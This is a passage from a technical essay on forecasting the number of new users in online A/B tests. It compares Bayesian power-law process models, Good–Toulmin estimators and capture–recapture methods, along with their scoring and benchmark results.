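In their work on genetic variants, Camerlenghi and colleagues instead treat K as unknown. They start with an infinite list of random positive numbers that has a power-law tail. Dividing every number by the largest turns the others into values between 0 and 1, which can serve as daily chances. The largest number thus determines how crowded the list is, and raising it to the power −α gives K. They give K a gamma distribution with shape c + 1 and rate β, which produces the stable beta-scaled process.

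The gamma distribution makes the updating easy. Write A₀ for the sum of αB(1 − α, d) over the days of the pilot, and A₁ for the same sum over the follow-up. Given K, the number of users in the pilot has a Poisson distribution with mean KA₀. After S users appear in the pilot, K again has a gamma distribution, now with shape S + c + 1 and rate β + A₀.

For a known K, the number of new users in the follow-up is also Poisson, with mean KA₁. Averaging over what we now believe about K gives a negative binomial distribution, by the same calculation that Fisher used for butterflies. Its mean is the forecast:

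U = (S + c + 1) A₁/(β + A₀).

The forecast now depends directly on the number of users seen. If the company that expected 450 users and saw 900 had expressed moderate uncertainty by setting c = 9, its forecast for week 2 would be 394 instead of 199. A larger c expresses more confidence in the original guess and moves the forecast less.

Camerlenghi and colleagues also prove that, among processes constructed by dividing by the largest number, only those that start from this kind of power-law list give a forecast that, once the parameters are set, depends on just the number of samples (here, days) and the number of distinct users. How often people returned affects the forecast only through the parameter estimates.

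### First appearances, active days and visits

Beraha and colleagues adapted the process to online experiments, with separate versions for logs of first appearances, active days and visit counts. The January 2024 paper contains the first two. Masoero and colleagues added the version for visit counts eight days later, and the later paper by Beraha and colleagues covers all three.

The versions for first appearances and active days use the same formula for new users, so their forecasts would be identical if they had the same α, c and β. But the first estimates α from how quickly first appearances decline, while the second estimates it from how many days each user was active.

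The active-day version uses more data, but it relies on people's habits remaining stable after their first visit. Beraha and colleagues think this is plausible if the trigger is logging in to an email account, but very unlikely if it is making a specific purchase, since someone who has just bought the product may not need another. When they simulated users who became less active after first appearing, the version for first appearances gave significantly better forecasts because the change doesn't affect the data it uses.

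For visit counts, the model gives each user a negative binomial number of visits per day. A user with parameter θ makes no visits on a given day with probability (1 − θ)^w, where w is the same for all users and must be estimated from the data. This is also the probability of making no visits over w independent days, each with probability 1 − θ of no visit, so the formulas for new users still apply if each day is counted as w days.

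### Fitting the parameters

Beraha and colleagues estimate α, c and β from the pilot in one of two ways. Setting them by hand for every test would be slow, and their interactions are hard to judge.

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the pilot data under the model, averaged over all possible lists of users. The analyst chooses the parameters that maximize it. In the running example, the version for first appearances gives α = 0.40 (standard error about 0.05). The active-day version gives α = 0.39 (standard error about 0.03), and its forecast for week 2 is 393.

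With this choice of β, both c and β cancel out of the forecast, leaving U = S × A₁/A₀. In the running example, A₀ is 2.299 and A₁ is 1.017 for one week, so the forecast is 900 × 1.017/2.299 = 398. This is why scaling the curve to 900 users gave the right answer earlier.

Curve fitting is a cruder method. Using only the data from day 1, the analyst forecasts the cumulative number of new users on each of days 2 to 7, and chooses the parameters that minimize the squared errors. In the running example, this gives α of about 0.38 and, after scaling to 900 users, a forecast of 387. Curve fitting is much faster on large data sets and needs only daily totals. On simulated data, the marginal likelihood was slightly more accurate, and Beraha and colleagues recommend it where possible.

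The marginal likelihood can have more than one peak, so they search for the highest one with an algorithm that improves a population of candidate settings at once. The search doesn't always find it. On seven four-week windows of the REES46 shopping log, they fitted the first-appearance version from 50 random starting points, and the typical accuracy fell into two clusters depending on the start. They advise running the search several times.

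### Forecasting total visits

An experimenter may also want to know how much activity to expect, including repeat visits. With the visit-count version, the forecast for people already seen is

(D₁/D₀)(T − αS),

where T is their total number of visits in the pilot. This extends the pilot's activity at a constant rate after subtracting α from each user's count. For a follow-up of equal length and α = 0.4, someone who visited once should make 0.6 visits and someone who visited 20 times should make 19.6. The subtraction has the same purpose as Good's adjusted counts, which predicted 0.72 active days for the one-day users, and it hardly affects frequent visitors.

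Suppose that the 900 users had made 3,000 visits in the pilot week. With α = 0.4, they should make 3,000 − 360 = 2,640 visits in week 2. New users add

(S + c + 1) αwD₁ B(1 − α, wD₀)/(β + A₀)

visits, where A₀ now uses the version of the sum that includes w. If w is 1, this is about 517 visits by the 398 new users, or 1.3 each.

### How many days until the target

A company often knows how many users a test needs and wants to find out how long to run it. It usually calculates that number from statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Under the standard formula that Beraha and colleagues use, a test with M users split equally between two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5.6/√M standard deviations. That is 0.19 standard deviations with 900 users and 0.13 with 1,800.

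The simplest estimate of the duration is the first day when the users seen so far plus the forecast new users reach the target. For a target of 1,800 users in the running example, that is day 28, or 21 days after the pilot. Assuming a constant rate would give seven days, and assuming the fixed pool of 9,900 from the previous section would give about 42.

The gap between the models widens quickly for higher targets. The endless-list model predicts that reaching 3,600 users will take about 17 more weeks, while the fixed-pool model predicts about nine years. Both models fit the pilot week tolerably well, so the pilot gives little basis for choosing between them. The endless-list wait is also sensitive to α, and would be about 202 days if α were 0.3 or 75 days if it were 0.5, the values two standard errors either side of the estimate.

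To get a range of durations, Beraha and colleagues simulate the future:

1. Draw a value of K from its gamma distribution.
2. Draw the number of new users on day 8 from a Poisson distribution with mean KαB(1 − α, 8), then do the same for day 9, and so on.
3. Stop when the total reaches the target, and record the day.

Repeating this 1,000 times gives a distribution of durations, but the simulation can be slow when the target is far away. A quicker method simulates complete growth curves up to a distant day, discards the least probable 5%, and draws a band around the rest. The interval runs from the day the band's top edge reaches the target to the day its bottom edge does. In one timing test, the band method took about 0.1 seconds, and the direct simulation took between 0.2 and almost 10 seconds. The band method gives wider intervals because each remaining curve has to stay inside the band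 every day, not just on the day it reaches the target.

### What the credible intervals leave out

A credible interval is a range that contains the true number with a stated probability, if the model is right. Beraha and colleagues calculate their intervals as if the fitted parameters were known exactly, and they warn that the intervals may therefore be unreliable when the parameters are uncertain or the model is wrong.

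In the running example, with α fixed at 0.4, the forecast for weeks 2 to 4 is 929 new users, with a 95% interval of ± 85 if c is near zero and ± 60 if c is very large. Changing α to 0.3 or 0.5 moves the forecast to 779 or 1,108, well outside either interval.

The pilot is also a poor guide to c, which describes how uncertain K was before the test, because a single pilot supplies only one total, S. The marginal likelihood is always highest when c is infinite, since a prior concentrated on the right level gives the observed total the highest probability. The negative binomial distribution then becomes a Poisson, and the extra width that the scaled process was supposed to provide disappears unless the analyst caps c.

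Balocchi and colleagues found a related problem in the Pitman–Yor process, a similar power-law model for species. They proved that an analyst with enough data can learn the model's α but can't learn its other parameter from a sample of any size. They advise caution with anything that depends on that other parameter.

Camerlenghi and colleagues checked their intervals on tumour data by refitting the model to 1,000 random subsets for each type of cancer. The share of intervals that contained the true number was closer to the stated rate than with the Indian buffet process, but the intervals were "still not perfect". Beraha and colleagues suggest either giving the parameters prior distributions, so that uncertainty about α widens the interval, or adjusting the interval's width until it would have contained the true number in the stated share of a company's past experiments.

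## Populations that grow, habits that change and people counted twice

The estimators described so far differ in how they handle rare visitors, but nearly all of them assume that people's habits stay the same, that nobody joins or leaves, and that the service recognises people when they return. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real services.

### Estimating a population that people join and leave

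Ecologists call a population open if animals join or leave it during the study. The standard method for open populations, the Jolly–Seber model, uses the dates on which researchers caught each animal, not just how many times they caught it.

Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, introduce the model with records of eider ducks. In one year researchers caught 211 ducks, and 141 of them already carried marks from earlier years. The Lincoln–Petersen method would need to know how many marked ducks were still in the area. Later catches make it possible to estimate this number:

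1. Another 99 marked ducks escaped capture that year but turned up later, so they must have been alive.
2. Of the 211 ducks released that year, researchers caught 128 again later, or 61%.
3. If the marked ducks that escaped were equally easy to catch later, the 99 were also about 61% of their group, which makes 163 ducks.
4. That gives 141 + 163 = 304 marked ducks, and a total population of 211 × 304/141 = 455.

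The same steps give 353 ducks for the following year. About 71% of the 455 had survived, which leaves room for some 32 newcomers. ("Survived" here means stayed in the study, since a duck that moves away looks the same as one that dies.)

The model can also separate ducks that had just arrived from ducks that were there the year before but weren't caught. Of the 40 unmarked ducks researchers caught in that following year, the model estimates that about 14 had just arrived and about 26 had been there already. A website's new users are a similar mixture.

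However, the model can't estimate the population in the first or last round of capture, because it needs both earlier and later catches. A forecast has to start from the last round. The model also assumes that all animals are equally easy to catch.

Kenneth Pollock's robust design relaxes the second restriction. Researchers sample on several days close together, wait, and then do the same again. They treat the population as closed within each cluster of days, so they can use methods that allow for heterogeneity, such as the jackknife. They then compare clusters to estimate how many animals left and joined. On a website, each week could be a cluster, but a one-week pilot would contain only one, which isn't enough to estimate turnover.

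### How many people work on Mechanical Turk?

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, including many psychology experiments. Amazon advertised more than 500,000 registered workers. Stewart and colleagues wanted to know how many of them a typical laboratory could reach.

Researchers pooled records from seven laboratories, covering 114,460 sessions by 33,408 workers between January 2012 and March 2015. They divided the period into 13 quarters and fitted the Jolly–Seber model to each laboratory separately. The average laboratory drew on about 7,300 workers in any quarter, and all seven together drew on about 11,800. About 26% of the average laboratory's workers left each quarter and about 1,900 new ones replaced them, so half of the pool was replaced in roughly seven months.

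Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, got a much larger number. They posted a five-cent survey every 15 minutes for 28 months and let each worker answer once every 30 days. 39,461 workers responded.

Their simplest estimate was close to Stewart and colleagues' figure for the seven laboratories. The survey reached 2,812 workers in April 2015 and 2,828 in June, with 593 in both months, which gives a Lincoln–Petersen estimate of 13,410. But the estimates rose as the gap between the months being compared grew, a sign that workers were leaving. Allowing for departures gave a half-life of 404 days and an average population of about 12,000.

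That figure can't be right, even with turnover. A stable workforce of 12,000 with a half-life of 404 days would include only about 29,700 different people over the whole period, fewer than the survey reached.

Difallah and colleagues attribute this to heterogeneity, meaning that some workers were more likely to respond than others. Many people answered just once, while a few answered almost every month. If all workers had been equally likely to respond, each would have had about a 25% chance every month, and hardly anyone who stayed throughout would have answered just once. Fitting a beta-binomial model to the response counts gave an estimate of 178,800 workers. Chao's method gave a lower bound of 97,579, and a model with three types of worker gave 125,000 to 130,000.

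Stewart and colleagues had also noticed that some workers turned up unusually often. When they removed everyone seen in ten or more quarters, the estimate for the seven laboratories rose only to 12,400. But this doesn't establish how much uneven participation affects the estimate, because the people missing from it are mostly those who rarely take part.

The two totals also measure different things. The 178,800 includes everyone who was available at some point in 28 months, whereas the 7,300 includes only the workers one laboratory can reach in a quarter. Laboratories often restrict who can take part, and very active workers fill small studies quickly. In Stewart and colleagues' data, the estimated pool was 3,400 for the smallest batches of tasks and 11,400 for the largest. The half-lives may differ for a similar reason, because a worker who loses interest in one laboratory's experiments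 leaves its pool but may stay on the platform.

The spread in Difallah and colleagues' fitted curve would make a Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the number of workers at one time too low by a factor of about four, so an estimate of 12,000 would correspond to roughly 50,000 workers. This is only a rough guide, because the curve mixes turnover with heterogeneity. Over 28 months, someone who answered twice and then left looks just like someone who stayed but seldom answered.

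Company records support the larger figures. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped*, counted 250,810 workers who had completed at least one task through TurkPrime, a company that helps researchers run studies on the platform. The research team has ties to the company. Between 15,000 and 30,000 US workers were active in a month, and 80,000 to 85,000 in a year.

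### Already there or just joined

Robinson and colleagues report an average of 4,683 new US workers each month, and that more than half of each year's workers were new. Here "new" means taking a first task through TurkPrime, not joining Mechanical Turk, so some of these workers may have been on the platform for years.

The new users in a forecast can be people who were already in the population but hadn't been observed, or people who join it later. The estimators are designed for the first group. Whether they also cover the second depends on what those people do after joining.

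Suppose that 100 people join a service every day, visit once and never return. After a week, the service has had 700 users, each seen on only one day. The Good–Toulmin forecast for week 2 is 700 new users, which is correct. The formula uses only visit counts, and these are the same as they would be for an endless supply of very rare visitors.

Now suppose that ten people join every day and then come back daily. After a week, ten of them have been active on one day, ten on two days, and so on up to seven. The Good–Toulmin forecast is

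10 − 10 + 10 − 10 + 10 − 10 + 10 = 10,

but 70 more will join in week 2. The formula treats frequent users as people who would have appeared at the start if they had been there, and so it misses most of the newcomers a company would most like to have. A model fitted to first appearances would do better here, because it would see a steady ten arrivals a day.

This error may be tolerable over a few weeks. At the turnover rates in the two Mechanical Turk studies, between 5% and 9% of workers would leave in four weeks. But over a year, the average laboratory in Stewart and colleagues' study would gain about 7,600 workers, more than its pool contains at any one time. Richardson and colleagues suspected that their forecasts at Amazon were too low because the pool was growing, and they propose adding up-to-date information about the population's size. A company that knows when each account was created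 could go further by applying the estimators only to existing accounts and forecasting sign-ups separately.

Some changes do not show up in the pilot data. Difallah and colleagues found that the share of US workers in their survey dropped sharply around May 2016, while the shares from Canada and Britain rose. They attribute this to Amazon reversing a 2012 policy that had restricted sign-ups from abroad. No estimator could have forecast those arrivals from April's data.

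### Messages in true and shuffled order

Eriksson shows how much a violation of exchangeability can affect forecasts. The data are one in every 100 messages sent on a social network over 193 days. Eriksson used each method to forecast, from the first part of the messages, how many people would appear in the whole set, then shuffled the messages 100 times and repeated the test. The table gives the error as a percentage of the number of people in the whole set.

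| | True order, 20% seen | Shuffled, 20% seen | True order, 50% seen | Shuffled, 50% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksson's weights | 42.8 | 9.6 | 16.8 | 4.4 |
| Smoothed Good–Toulmin | 41.6 | 11.1 | 20.4 | 3.3 |
| Power law, α = φ₁/S | 19.2 | 26.7 | 14.9 | 4.7 |
| Power law, maximum likelihood α | 6.9 | 34.0 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| Always forecast zero new users | 69.3 | 62.8 | 40.4 | 31.3 |

The last row shows the share of people still to come. Halfway through the messages, it was 40% in true order but 31% after shuffling, so newcomers kept arriving faster than the shuffled order would suggest. We'd expect this if people were joining the network.

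The errors look small partly because they are measured against all users, including those already seen. Measured against new users alone, the smoothed Good–Toulmin forecast at the halfway point was off by about 50% with the data in true order and 11% after shuffling. Order made little difference for *Hamlet*, where the same method, given 20% of the words, had an error of 4.6% in true order and 5.8% after shuffling.

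The ranking also changed. With 20% of the messages, the power law with a maximum likelihood α was the worst of the four methods on shuffled data and the best in true order. I suspect this was luck, because a method that forecasts too many new users for a stable population may be about right for a growing one. I can't confirm this from the table, since Eriksson gives only the size of the errors, not their direction, and there was only one run in true order.

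As a check, Eriksson suggests splitting the data you have and forecasting the later part from the earlier part. In the running example, 657 users came in the first four days. If the order of days carries no information, about 425 of them should have come once, 132 twice, 56 three times and 44 on all four days. For the next three days r is 3/4, and the Good–Toulmin forecast is

319 − 74 + 24 − 14 ≈ 254.

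The actual number was 91 + 80 + 72 = 243, well within the margin of about ±46. But this check is weak for a small service. Adding the ten daily joiners from before would raise the actual number to 273 and the forecast only to 257, yet the forecast would still pass. A short pilot also can't test whether habits will hold over a much longer follow-up.

### Weekly cycles, promotions and treatments

A pilot that runs from Monday to Friday misses people who visit only at weekends. Running it for a full week largely fixes this. If one of these people has a 50% chance of visiting on each weekend day, they have a 25% chance of not appearing that week, compared with 34% under a model that spreads the same activity evenly over seven days.

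Difallah and colleagues found a strong daily cycle on Mechanical Turk but no weekly one. US workers made up about 45% of respondents at 10:00 UTC and about 90% at midnight. The results of a pilot lasting only hours would therefore depend heavily on when it started.

Promotions can distort the forecast more. Suppose a promotion on day 5 of the running example brings in 200 extra people who visit once. The number of one-day users rises from 500 to 700, and the Good–Toulmin forecast for week 2 rises from 400 to 600, as if the promotion would be repeated. The damped three-week forecast rises by 520. Daily data would show the problem, because a seventh of the one-day users, or 100, should have come on day 7, but only 72 new people came that day.

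In an A/B test, the treatment itself can change the frequency counts. Suppose the new version discourages 60 of the 180 two-day users from making their second visit. There are now 560 one-day users and 120 two-day users. The Good–Toulmin forecast rises from 400 to 520, even though the product is worse and nothing has changed for the people who haven't come yet.

Users first appear on the same dates in both cases, so a forecast based only on those dates stays at 398. This is why Beraha and colleagues prefer such data here. The forecast still assumes that the treatment doesn't affect who arrives, which would be false if users of the new version invited their friends.

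### One person, several identities

Mechanical Turk gives each worker a unique identifier, so researchers can recognise the same person across laboratories. Many websites rely instead on cookies, small files stored by the browser. Someone who deletes their cookies or switches from a laptop to a phone looks like a new user, often one who visited on only one day.

Suppose that 50 of the 500 one-day users in the running example are really people already counted that week under another identity. To correct the data, I remove these 50 users and reassign their 50 active days to other users. Frequent visitors have more chances to return under a new identity, so I divide the days roughly in proportion to activity. Fifteen of the days go to other one-day users, who become two-day users. The numbers of users active on one through seven days are then 435, 183, 93, 53, 31, 22 and 33.

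| | As recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Users seen in the pilot | 900 | 850 |
| Good–Toulmin, one week | 400 | 334 |
| Power law with α = φ₁/S, one week | 423 | 362 |
| Endless list fitted to first appearances, one week | 398 | about 340 |
| Damped Good–Toulmin, three weeks | 785 | 605 |
| Chao's lower bound on people never seen | 694 | 517 |

Misidentifying 50 people makes the pilot total 6% too high, but it makes the one-week forecasts about 17% to 20% too high and the three-week forecast 30% too high. The forecast errors are larger because the forecasts depend heavily on the number of one-day users.

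Using only first appearances doesn't help. A returning visitor can be mistaken for a new one only after a first visit, so false arrivals increase during the week. They would make up about 5 of the 164 arrivals on day 2 and 10 of the 72 on day 7. Arrivals therefore seem to fall more slowly than they do, and the model fits a longer tail of rare visitors.

Comparing the forecast with what happens next may not reveal the error either. The corrected pilot has 960 return visits (counting one per active day), so the 50 mistakes are about 5% of them. If the same share of return visits is misread in week 2, the log will contain about 77 false new users on top of the 334 real ones. The total of 411 is close to the original forecast of 400, so the forecast would seem accurate. But an experimenter who needs independent people would have fewer than the number logged, and some of them may have seen both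 versions of the product, because a new cookie can mean a new random assignment.

Shared devices cause the opposite error, since a family using one tablet may look like a single frequent user. Eriksson mentions another kind of double counting in surveys of tropical fish, where several divers may report the same specimen. Recording only whether each species was seen on a dive removes those duplicates. Counting active days similarly removes repeat visits within a day, but only when the service knows the visits came from one person. A company with some logged-in users can measure how often their cookies change and use that rate to correct the counts, though people who log in may differ from those who don't.

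## How the forecasts are scored and how the methods compare

Suppose 900 new users come to the service in the running example during weeks 2 to 4. The forecasts for those weeks in the earlier sections range from 636 to 56,580. The table gives three scores for each of them and for a forecast of zero.

| Method | Forecast | Accuracy v | Percentage error | Error relative to all users seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
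| Fixed pool of 9,900 | 636 | 0.71 | 29% | 15% |
| Smoothed Good–Toulmin | 787 | 0.87 | 13% | 6% |
| Endless list of users | 929 | 0.97 | 3% | 2% |
| Power law, α = φ₁/S | 1,044 | 0.84 | 16% | 8% |
| Undamped Good–Toulmin | 56,580 | 0 | 6,187% | 3,093% |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

The methods' ranking depends on the number I assumed. If only 750 people had come, the smoothed Good–Toulmin forecast would have scored best, with v = 0.95, and the endless list would have scored 0.76. One outcome isn't enough to rank methods whose forecasts are this close, so researchers compare them over many tests.

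### What accuracy v leaves out

The accuracy v is one minus the relative error in the forecast of new users, cut off at zero:

v = 1 − min(|actual − forecast|/actual, 1).

Beraha and colleagues use the score v for their main comparisons. A perfect forecast scores 1, and any forecast that is wrong by 100% or more scores 0, so forecasts of 56,580 and zero both score 0. The difference matters to an experimenter, who would end the test far too early on the first forecast, while the second would suggest that there is no point in continuing.

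The cut-off is useful because it keeps one extreme error from dominating the average. Suppose a method were exactly right in 99 tests but forecast 56,580 new users in the hundredth, when the true number was 900. Its average percentage error would be 62%, even though no single test had an error near that, while its average v would be 0.99.

Both measures favour low forecasts, so a method that tends to forecast too few users can score better than a more balanced one. This is because a forecast can be too high by any amount but can't be more than 100% too low. Suppose a forecaster thinks 300, 900 and 2,700 new users are equally likely. Forecasting 900, the middle value, gives an average v of 0.44, while forecasting 300 gives 0.48.

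Chance also limits the score in small tests. A forecaster who knew every user's rate would still typically miss by about 24 when expecting 900 new users, which gives a v of about 0.97. When expecting 10, the same forecaster would typically miss by about 2.5, which gives a v of only about 0.75. A low v in a small test may therefore be weak evidence against the method.

### Errors relative to everyone seen

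Eriksson measures errors as a percentage of everyone seen in the pilot and follow-up together, which is 1,800 people here. This makes short forecasts look especially good. If 68 new users arrive on day 8, a forecast of zero has an error of only 7%, because the 900 users already seen count towards the total. Eriksson guards against this by including the always-zero forecast in the comparison.

This measure is still reasonable for some purposes. The width of a confidence interval depends on the total number of users in the test, not on how many of them are new. An experimenter who relied on the forecast of 636 new users would expect 1,536 users in total but get 1,800. The expected interval would be only about 8% wider than the real one, even though the forecast of new users was 29% too low.

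### Averages over tests of different sizes

Root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, measured in users. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, and in practice the largest errors come from the largest tests.

For example, suppose one test has a million new users and 99 others have 900 each. Method A is 10% off in the large test and exactly right in the others. Method B is 9% off in the large test and forecasts zero in the others. Method B has the lower root mean square error, at about 9,000 against 10,000, but it is useless in 99 of the 100 tests. A company that cares mostly about its largest tests might still prefer it. In the tests at Amazon by Richardson and colleagues, the beta-geometric model's lead over a random forest mostly disappeared under root mean square error.

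In their January 2024 paper, Beraha and colleagues compared nine methods on 210 A/B tests, which ranged from fewer than 1,000 users to about ten million. They note that a handful of the tests would dominate a mean squared error, so they ranked the methods on each test and counted how often each method came first, in the top two or in the top three.

Their two models did best, coming first more than twice as often as the beta-geometric model. The version fitted to first appearances consistently did better than the one fitted to active days. The other competitors were the Indian buffet process, the beta-binomial model, linear programming, two jackknives and Good–Toulmin.

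Counting wins gives every test the same weight but ignores the margins, so a method that wins by one user gets as much credit as one that wins by a million. The count also depends on which other methods are compared, because two similar methods can split the first places. The best of nine forecasts may still be too inaccurate to plan with. Beraha and colleagues point out that advertising campaigns can greatly affect how many people take part, and they had no data on those campaigns.

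The median of v avoids some of these difficulties, since no single test can dominate it and it keeps some information about the size of the error. It describes only the middle test, though. From a median of 0.72, we know that the error was at least 28% in half of the tests, but not how bad the worst forecasts were.

### Errors in days

An experimenter with a target number of users can measure how many days early or late the forecast was. In the running example, 900 new users double the size of the pilot. Suppose they take exactly 21 days to arrive.

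| Method | Forecast wait for 900 new users | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 7 days | 14 days too short |
| Power law, α = φ₁/S | about 17 days | about 4 days too short |
| Endless list of users | 21 days | 0 |
| Fixed pool of 9,900 | about 42 days | about 21 days too long |

Extrapolating at a constant rate does better than the fixed pool by this measure, but much worse by v. Its forecast of 2,700 new users in three weeks has a v of 0, compared with 0.71 for the fixed pool.

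A forecast of the wait can be too short by at most the wait itself, here 21 days, but too long by years. Measuring error in days therefore favours methods that expect too many users, since they forecast too short a wait. The other measure, v, favours methods that expect too few, so a method that does well on both measures is more convincing than one that does well on only one.

### Proper scores

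All of these measures evaluate a single predicted number. But several of the models give a probability for every possible number of new users, and a good score should also reflect whether those probabilities are reasonable.

A score is proper if forecasters expect their best average result when they report the probabilities they believe. One example is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed number of new users, so lower scores are better.

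The endless-list forecast of 929 had a 95% interval of ± 60 or ± 85, depending on the parameter c, and the power-law forecast was 1,044 ± 126. Treating all three as normal distributions gives these approximate scores:

| Forecast | If 900 new users come | If 780 come |
|---|---|---|
| 929 ± 60 | 4.8 | 16.2 |
| 929 ± 85 | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| 1,044 ± 126 | 7.6 | 13.5 |

The narrow interval scores slightly better when the forecast is nearly right and much worse when it isn't. With 780 new users, it scores worse than even the power-law forecast, whose central number is further from the truth. The accuracy v would give the first two rows the same score in both cases.

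Another proper score, the continuous ranked probability score, compares the forecast's cumulative probabilities with the actual number of new users. It is measured in users. For methods that give only one number, it equals the absolute error, so they can be included in the comparison. If 900 new users come, the score is about 18 for either version of the endless-list forecast and about 108 for the power-law forecast.

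Both scores are hard to combine across tests of different sizes. The ranked probability score grows with the number of users, so large tests dominate its average. Large tests can also dominate the average logarithmic score when forecast intervals are too narrow. If a model forecasts a million new users with a standard deviation of 1,000 and is off by 10%, its score is about 5,000, enough to outweigh thousands of ordinary tests.

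Beraha and colleagues concentrate on single-number forecasts and on the time needed to reach a target. They don't use a proper score for their probability forecasts, although their model provides everything needed to calculate one. Eriksson measures how often prediction intervals contain the true number, which checks the probabilities but doesn't reward narrower intervals.

### A test on simulated users

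Beraha and colleagues compared their models with Good–Toulmin, the jackknife and linear programming on the simulated populations from the section on fixed pools, where the nth most active of a million people has an n^(−τ) chance of appearing each day. They generated 100 data sets for each of four values of τ from 0.6 to 0.9 and forecast 50 days ahead from a five-day pilot, so r = 10.

The earlier paper by Masoero and colleagues reports the same kind of test. Their visit-count model did about as well as the Indian buffet process and an earlier scaled-process model. They left Good–Toulmin and the lower-order jackknives out of the plot because those methods did significantly worse.

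This is a very hard test for methods that make no assumption about rare users. With τ = 0.6, the pilot should contain about 3,100 active days, and an r of 10 is already above the logarithm of that number, which is about 8. The smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator would use four coin tosses and count only about 52% of the rarest users.

However, even assuming a constant arrival rate would do fairly well on this test, because almost everyone in these populations is a rare visitor and arrivals barely slow down. By a rough calculation from the expected numbers, a constant rate would give about 31,000 new users when τ is 0.6, compared with the correct 29,000, for a v of about 0.93. When τ is 0.9, v would still be about 0.84. A constant rate failed badly in the running example, so a good result on these simulated populations is weak evidence that a method can handle falling arrivals.

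The simulation departs from the assumptions of the winning models. The number of simulated people whose daily chance is above x is roughly x^(−1/τ), up to the limit of a million people. The exponent 1/τ is between 1.1 and 1.7, while the endless-list model requires its α to be below 1. That model's success therefore shows that it can forecast well for some populations it doesn't describe exactly.

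### The data from real users

Beraha and colleagues use four collections of real data in the current version of their paper:

| Data | What they record | How the forecasts are tested |
|---|---|---|
| REES46 | 380 million views, cart additions and purchases by 15.6 million people over seven months | Seven separate four-week windows, and many overlapping ones |
| UCI Online Retail | A year of purchases by 4,339 customers of a British online shop | 13 separate four-week windows |
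| ASOS | First triggers in 72 experiments with 144 treatment arms | Selected arms, with follow-ups of different lengths |
| Production tests | 759 company experiments | Forecasts from a short pilot |

The first two datasets are shopping logs, not A/B tests. Beraha and colleagues cut them into windows and treat the first seven days of each window as a pilot. As in a real experiment, someone who visited the shop the month before still counts as new if they did not visit during the pilot. But the logs include no treatment that could change how often people return, and every visitor counts, not just those who reach a particular trigger.

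For REES46, they also start a new window on every possible day. This produces 186 windows with a three-week follow-up, 157 with a 50-day follow-up and 107 with a 100-day follow-up, for values of r from 3 to about 14. These windows help show how accuracy changes with distance, but they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate windows would, because two neighbouring four-week windows share 27 of their 28 days.

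The 13 windows in the UCI data don't overlap, but the shop has so few customers that chance can noticeably affect the score in any one window.

The ASOS data come from real experiments and contain only the number of people triggering for the first time each day. Beraha and colleagues fitted the first-appearance model by maximising its marginal likelihood. They fitted the visit-count model and the Indian buffet process to the cumulative curve instead, because the data lack information on return visits. The models' scores on ASOS therefore partly reflect these different fitting methods.

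### Median accuracy

On the seven separate REES46 windows, the visit-count model had a median v of 0.90, the Indian buffet process 0.81 and the first-appearance model 0.47. In a test with 900 new users, these scores would mean errors of 90, 171 and 477 users.

Each median is the score of a single window out of seven, so these numbers are not very precise. The first-appearance model's median also depends on where the fitting starts. It was around 0.47 for 37 of the 50 random starts and around 0.58 for the other 13. Beraha and colleagues report the lower, more common result. The other two models were stable, as were all the methods on the 186 overlapping windows.

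The low score of the first-appearance model is surprising, since it did best in the ranking of 210 A/B tests. All three versions of the model forecast new users with essentially the same formula, so much of the gap on REES46 must come from the fitted parameters. Perhaps seven daily totals are too few to determine the curve well, while the visit histories of the same people narrow the choice. In the A/B tests, people's habits may have changed after their first trigger, which would make those histories misleading.

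On ASOS, the median v was 0.72 for the best of three models, 0.50 for the second and 0.16 for the third. Even the best model was off by at least 28% in half of the cases. By this measure, the third model's typical forecast was hardly better than a forecast of zero, although v alone doesn't indicate whether it was far too low or far too high.

The same model can thus give very different results on different data. A company with a record of past tests could compare the methods on those tests, which would be more informative than a median from another company's website.

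### How close the forecast durations were

Beraha and colleagues measured errors in days by forecasting when a test would reach a given multiple of the users in its pilot. On the ASOS data, with a target of double the pilot, the best model was off by 12.4 days and its main rivals by 15.7 to 17.6 days. This 21% to 30% reduction in error is useful, but 12 days is still a large error for someone deciding whether to extend a test by one week or two.

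The third-order jackknife stayed close to most of the other methods in this comparison, which is a good result for an old and simple formula. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the jackknife requires the numbers of users who appeared once, twice and three times, and ASOS records only first appearances. Beraha and colleagues don't explain how they fitted the jackknife.

One possibility is to recover the counts from the daily arrivals, as in the first section. The estimated number of users seen three times is 35 × (day-5 arrivals − 2 × day-6 arrivals + day-7 arrivals). In the running example, this gives 35 × (91 − 160 + 72) = 105, which is close to the true 90, but ordinary variation in the daily arrivals would give the estimate a standard error of about 770. In a test with 9 million users, the standard error would be less than 10% of the count. If the jackknife was computed from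 counts recovered this way, its performance should depend heavily on the size of the test.

This comparison leaves out tests that never reached the target, because nobody knows how long they would have taken. Leaving them out makes optimistic methods look better. Suppose the test in the running example stopped after 28 days with 880 new users, 20 short of doubling the pilot. A constant-rate forecast of seven days would be wrong by more than 14 days, but the comparison wouldn't count that error. It also wouldn't credit a pessimistic forecast for being right.

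Some of this information could be kept. If a test has run for 21 days after the pilot without reaching its target, any forecast shorter than 21 days is too short by at least the difference. Counting those minimum errors would penalise methods that are consistently too optimistic, without anyone having to guess when the test would have reached its target.

### Who made the comparisons

The researchers who ran the comparisons also developed the winning models. That doesn't invalidate the results, but developers usually know best how to fit their own method, and they choose the data and the measure. They also developed some of the rival methods. Masoero and Favaro helped to develop the Indian buffet forecasts in *More for less*, and Richardson, who introduced the beta-geometric model, co-wrote the new paper.

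The code and prepared data for REES46, UCI and ASOS are public, with fixed random starting points, so others can repeat those comparisons or add a new method. The 759 production tests are not public.

In the first version of their paper, which used 1,774 production tests, Beraha and colleagues wrote that their method "consistently outperforms state-of-the-art alternatives", but they described it as only competitive with the best alternative on ASOS. They softened the overall claim in the current version. Masoero and colleagues had also called their own model competitive on both the production tests and ASOS, and "competitive" seems a better description of results that vary this much between data sets.

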